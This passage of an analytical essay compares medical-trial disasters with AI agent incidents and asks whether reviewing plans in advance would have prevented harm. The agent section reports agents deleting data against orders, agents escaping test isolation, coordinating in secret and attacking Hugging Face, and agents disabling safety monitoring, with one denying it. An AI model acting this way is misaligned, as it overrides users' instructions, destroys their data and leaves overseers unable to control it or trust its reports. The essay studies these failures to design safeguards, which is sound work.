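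Stricter enforcement of the protocol would not have prevented the harm. The regulator found only minor discrepancies in how staff had run the trial, and none contributed to the injuries, according to PharmaTimes' *MHRA verdict on TGN1412 trial finds faults*. Lawyers for the injured men objected that the regulator was investigating a trial it had approved, but the Royal Statistical Society also accepted that staff had followed the protocol.

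### Jesse Gelsinger in Philadelphia, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. He died four days later from a massive immune reaction to the virus.

Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that in 1995, members of a federal committee on gene research questioned the use of patients with mild disease and the plan to infuse the virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead, and the committee approved the study by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. The FDA, the US drug regulator, later asked for the original route because it expected this to keep more of the virus in the liver, but nobody told the committee. Gelsinger therefore received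 the virus by the route the committee had questioned, and nobody can say whether the other route would have saved him.

The consent form warned of life-threatening liver inflammation, but the reaction that killed Gelsinger affected his whole body. Monkeys had suffered a similar reaction at about 15 times his dose, but only minor liver effects at the dose he received. The original reviewers could not have seen some of these results, which came after the boards had approved the study.

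The clearest failures came during the trial. The protocol required the team to halt the trial if even one participant developed a severe side effect. The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing; James M. Wilson, M.D., Ph.D* (2002) alleges that the team did not halt after two participants had severe rises in liver enzymes. Five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, the team told the university's ethics board that "No serious adverse effects have occurred as a result of this study." The FDA counted six participants who had developed severe side effects since the previous report.

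A halt might not have saved Gelsinger. The regulator knew about at least one severe reaction and responded by requiring the team to treat an extra participant at that dose, so it might also have allowed the trial to resume after a halt.

The team had also agreed to the regulator's condition that a man be treated only as the third person at each dose, because male patients might be more fragile. The regulator alleged that a man was the second person to receive the highest dose, and Steinbrook identifies Gelsinger as the second. If the team had kept to the agreement, Gelsinger would have had to wait for another participant's results.

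The protocol also contributed. Gelsinger's ammonia level was acceptable when he enrolled but too high just before treatment. Wilson, who led the institute, later told Scientific American that the protocol was not clear about when patients had to meet the limit. A reviewer could have spotted that ambiguity. An earlier change to the limit, from 50 to 70 micromoles, was easier to miss because, according to the FDA, the team included it in a revised protocol but left it out of the list of changes it gave the ethics board.

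Wilson contested many of the allegations. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the institute maintained that it had properly enrolled Gelsinger and that nobody could have foreseen his death. In 2005, the researchers and their institutions settled a government case over alleged false statements without accepting the allegations. The case is strong evidence that ethics boards depend on accurate reports, but weaker evidence that any particular departure killed Gelsinger.

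### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, 2016

The trial in Rennes tested BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial. Ninety volunteers took it, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Six of them, all on the highest dose, went into hospital in January 2016. One died and four suffered brain damage, according to *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (Medical Xpress, 2016).

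Little of the evidence available beforehand pointed to a risk of brain damage. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in medical regulation, reports that an expert committee found Bial had carried out its animal studies properly and seen no comparable toxicity. The regulator had received no reports of serious side effects from the trial's earlier stages, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper.

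The dosing plan looked riskier. The experts thought the last dose increases were "too abrupt" and questioned the choice of maximum dose, according to CenterWatch's *Disclosures bring continued focus to Bial trial*. But they noted that there were no clear international rules for how quickly to raise doses, so a cautious reviewer could have asked for smaller steps but had no standard to cite. The French social affairs inspectorate (IGAS, 2016) found that Bial had thought the risk low enough that it planned no special precautions.

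Accounts differ on how much the protocol was to blame. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016), the inspectorate cleared the approved protocol of blame and faulted how the research company Biotrial carried it out. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, relayed French newspaper reports that the inspectorate had called the protocol flawed. The inspectorate's interim report had found that Biotrial largely followed proper procedures.

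The least disputed failure is that Biotrial kept dosing the rest of the group after the first volunteer went into hospital. Stopping at once would have spared them further exposure, but it might not have prevented all the injuries because they had already taken several doses.

### Four cases involving AI agents

Less is publicly known about AI agent incidents than about the medical cases, and the accounts often come from the company or user involved. None of the accounts used here describes anyone approving a written plan, so we can only infer what a plan would have contained.

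**The researcher's inbox, 2026.** *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her, and ignored her when she told it to stop. A plan would probably have listed the deletions, since deleting messages was an obvious way to clear an inbox, and she could have refused them. But the agent would have had to wait for her answer, and it had already failed to do that. Software that blocked deletions until she approved them would have protected the messages.

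**Replit's deleted database, 2025.** Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes (a code freeze), but it deleted the application's live database. It then told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

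A plan written before the freeze would probably not have included the deletion, because the agent seems to have decided to delete the data in response to what it found while working. Separating the databases addresses the problem more directly than reviewing a plan. The recovery of the data also shows how much a backup can reduce the harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored.

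A plan written at the start would probably have described only the assigned exercise. Even if some agents had later written plans that mentioned Hugging Face, a person reading them one at a time could easily have missed that hundreds of agents were working together. Effectively isolating the agents could have prevented the attack, and someone watching their communications might have stopped it early.

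**Weakened monitoring, October 2026.** OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

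Plan review might have helped more here, because an agent that believes it has permission to change the monitoring has less reason to leave that step out of its plan. A reviewer who saw the step could have corrected the misunderstanding. But the agent might have described the step vaguely, or thought of it only after the review. Monitoring is also supposed to catch the agent's departures from the plan, so the agent must not be able to switch it off.

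### Comparing the cases

The answers below are judgements based on these accounts.

| Case | Was the danger visible in the approved plan? | Did the work depart from the plan? | What could have stopped or reduced the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexamethonium | Not in the protocol alone, but easy to look up | Yes | A literature search before approval, or a pause after the first illness |
| TGN1412 | The short gaps between doses were visible, but the drug's effect was uncertain | Not in any way that mattered | Longer gaps, for five of the six men |
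| Gelsinger | Partly | Yes, according to the regulator | Accurate safety reports and an enforced stopping rule, though neither was certain to save him |
| BIA 10-2474 | The steep dose increases were visible, but the brain damage was not foreseeable | Accounts differ | Stopping all doses after the first illness, at least for some volunteers |
| Inbox | No approved plan | The agent ignored an instruction to ask first | A block on deletion without approval |
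| Replit | Probably no approved plan | The agent broke the freeze | No access to the live database |
| Hugging Face | Probably no approved plan | The agents left the test's boundaries | Effective isolation, or monitoring of their communications |
| Weakened monitoring | Probably no approved plan | The agents exceeded their instructions | Monitoring that agents cannot change |

In the hexamethonium and Rennes cases, researchers gave the drug to more people after someone had fallen ill. The researchers in Gelsinger's trial also continued after severe reactions that should have triggered a halt. In London, researchers gave the doses so close together that the first reaction came too late to protect anyone else. Reviewers can address this problem without predicting the exact injury by requiring enough time between steps for harm to appear and a rule for stopping when it does.

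The same approach would suit an agent. A reviewer who doesn't know what might go wrong on the shared drive could still require the agent to move one folder and wait a day to see whether any program fails before continuing. If the payroll program depended on a file in that folder, the wait would limit the damage, but only if the program ran during that day. Software would have to enforce the pause, since the agent did not follow the researcher's instruction to ask first.

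### Near misses

Cases in which a reviewer stopped a dangerous plan would be more direct evidence of prevention, but they rarely become public. The closest example followed the TGN1412 trial. The British regulator identified six other first-in-human studies, approved or under consideration, that had not begun. All six sponsors agreed to wait for expert advice, according to the Royal Statistical Society. Some volunteers may have avoided injury, but the delays alone don't show that any of the studies was dangerous, and the review happened only because six men had already been hurt in the TGN1412 trial.

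GAO's fictitious device, a gel, is a clearer example of reviewers recognising a danger, since two of the three boards rejected it. But no patient was ever going to receive the gel, so the rejections didn't prevent any actual harm.

Organisations that use agents could collect better evidence by testing the plans that reviewers reject as dangerous. They could run each original plan on an isolated copy of their systems and record what the agent destroys or tries to send out. This would separate real near misses from false alarms.

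### What cases cannot show

Case reports can't show how often review works, because a successful review usually leaves no disaster to investigate. If one review board stops 99 of 100 lethal protocols and another approves the only one it receives, each has one disaster on its record.

An investigator who studies only disasters also underestimates how often harmful plans reveal their dangers, because reviewers have already removed some of the visible ones. In the earlier worked example, 60% of the harmful plans contain a visible danger, but only 44% of the harms that get past review (3.1 of 7.1) come from such plans.

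Published cases are not a representative sample of failures either. After Gelsinger's death, US agencies learned that 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the previous seven years. Researchers had reported only 39 of these incidents promptly, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Many of the volunteers may already have been seriously ill, so the treatments did not necessarily cause these events. In one trial, three of the first six participants died, but all had terminal cancer, Steinbrook notes. Gelsinger's death was much easier to recognise as a research disaster because he was 18 and had mild disease.

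Deaths in early drug trials are also rare. A speaker at the *EUFEMED London Conference 2017* counted 12 reported deaths worldwide over 50 years, five of them possibly caused by the drug, and put the risk at one in 500,000 participants. The true number may be higher, given how many gene therapy incidents went unreported. Companies and users also choose which agent failures to make public, and a deleted database attracts more attention than a subtle error in a spreadsheet.

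Hindsight biases the evidence in the other direction by making dangers look more visible than they were. Once investigators know that a drug caused brain damage, a steep increase in dose looks like an obvious warning. Objections and advice recorded before the harm are better evidence that the danger was visible. In the hexamethonium case, the research on lung damage was already in print. For the TGN1412 dosing schedule, a 2005 textbook had already recommended leaving enough time between volunteers. The criticism of the Rennes dosing plan is weaker evidence because it came from experts who knew how the trial had ended.

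Researchers could test for hindsight bias by mixing the original protocols with similar ones from trials that hurt nobody, removing the drugs' names, and asking reviewers who don't recognise the cases which studies they would stop. If the reviewers objected to the harmless protocols just as often, the danger was probably less visible than it now seems. The same test would work for agents' plans if someone had saved them before the agents began work.
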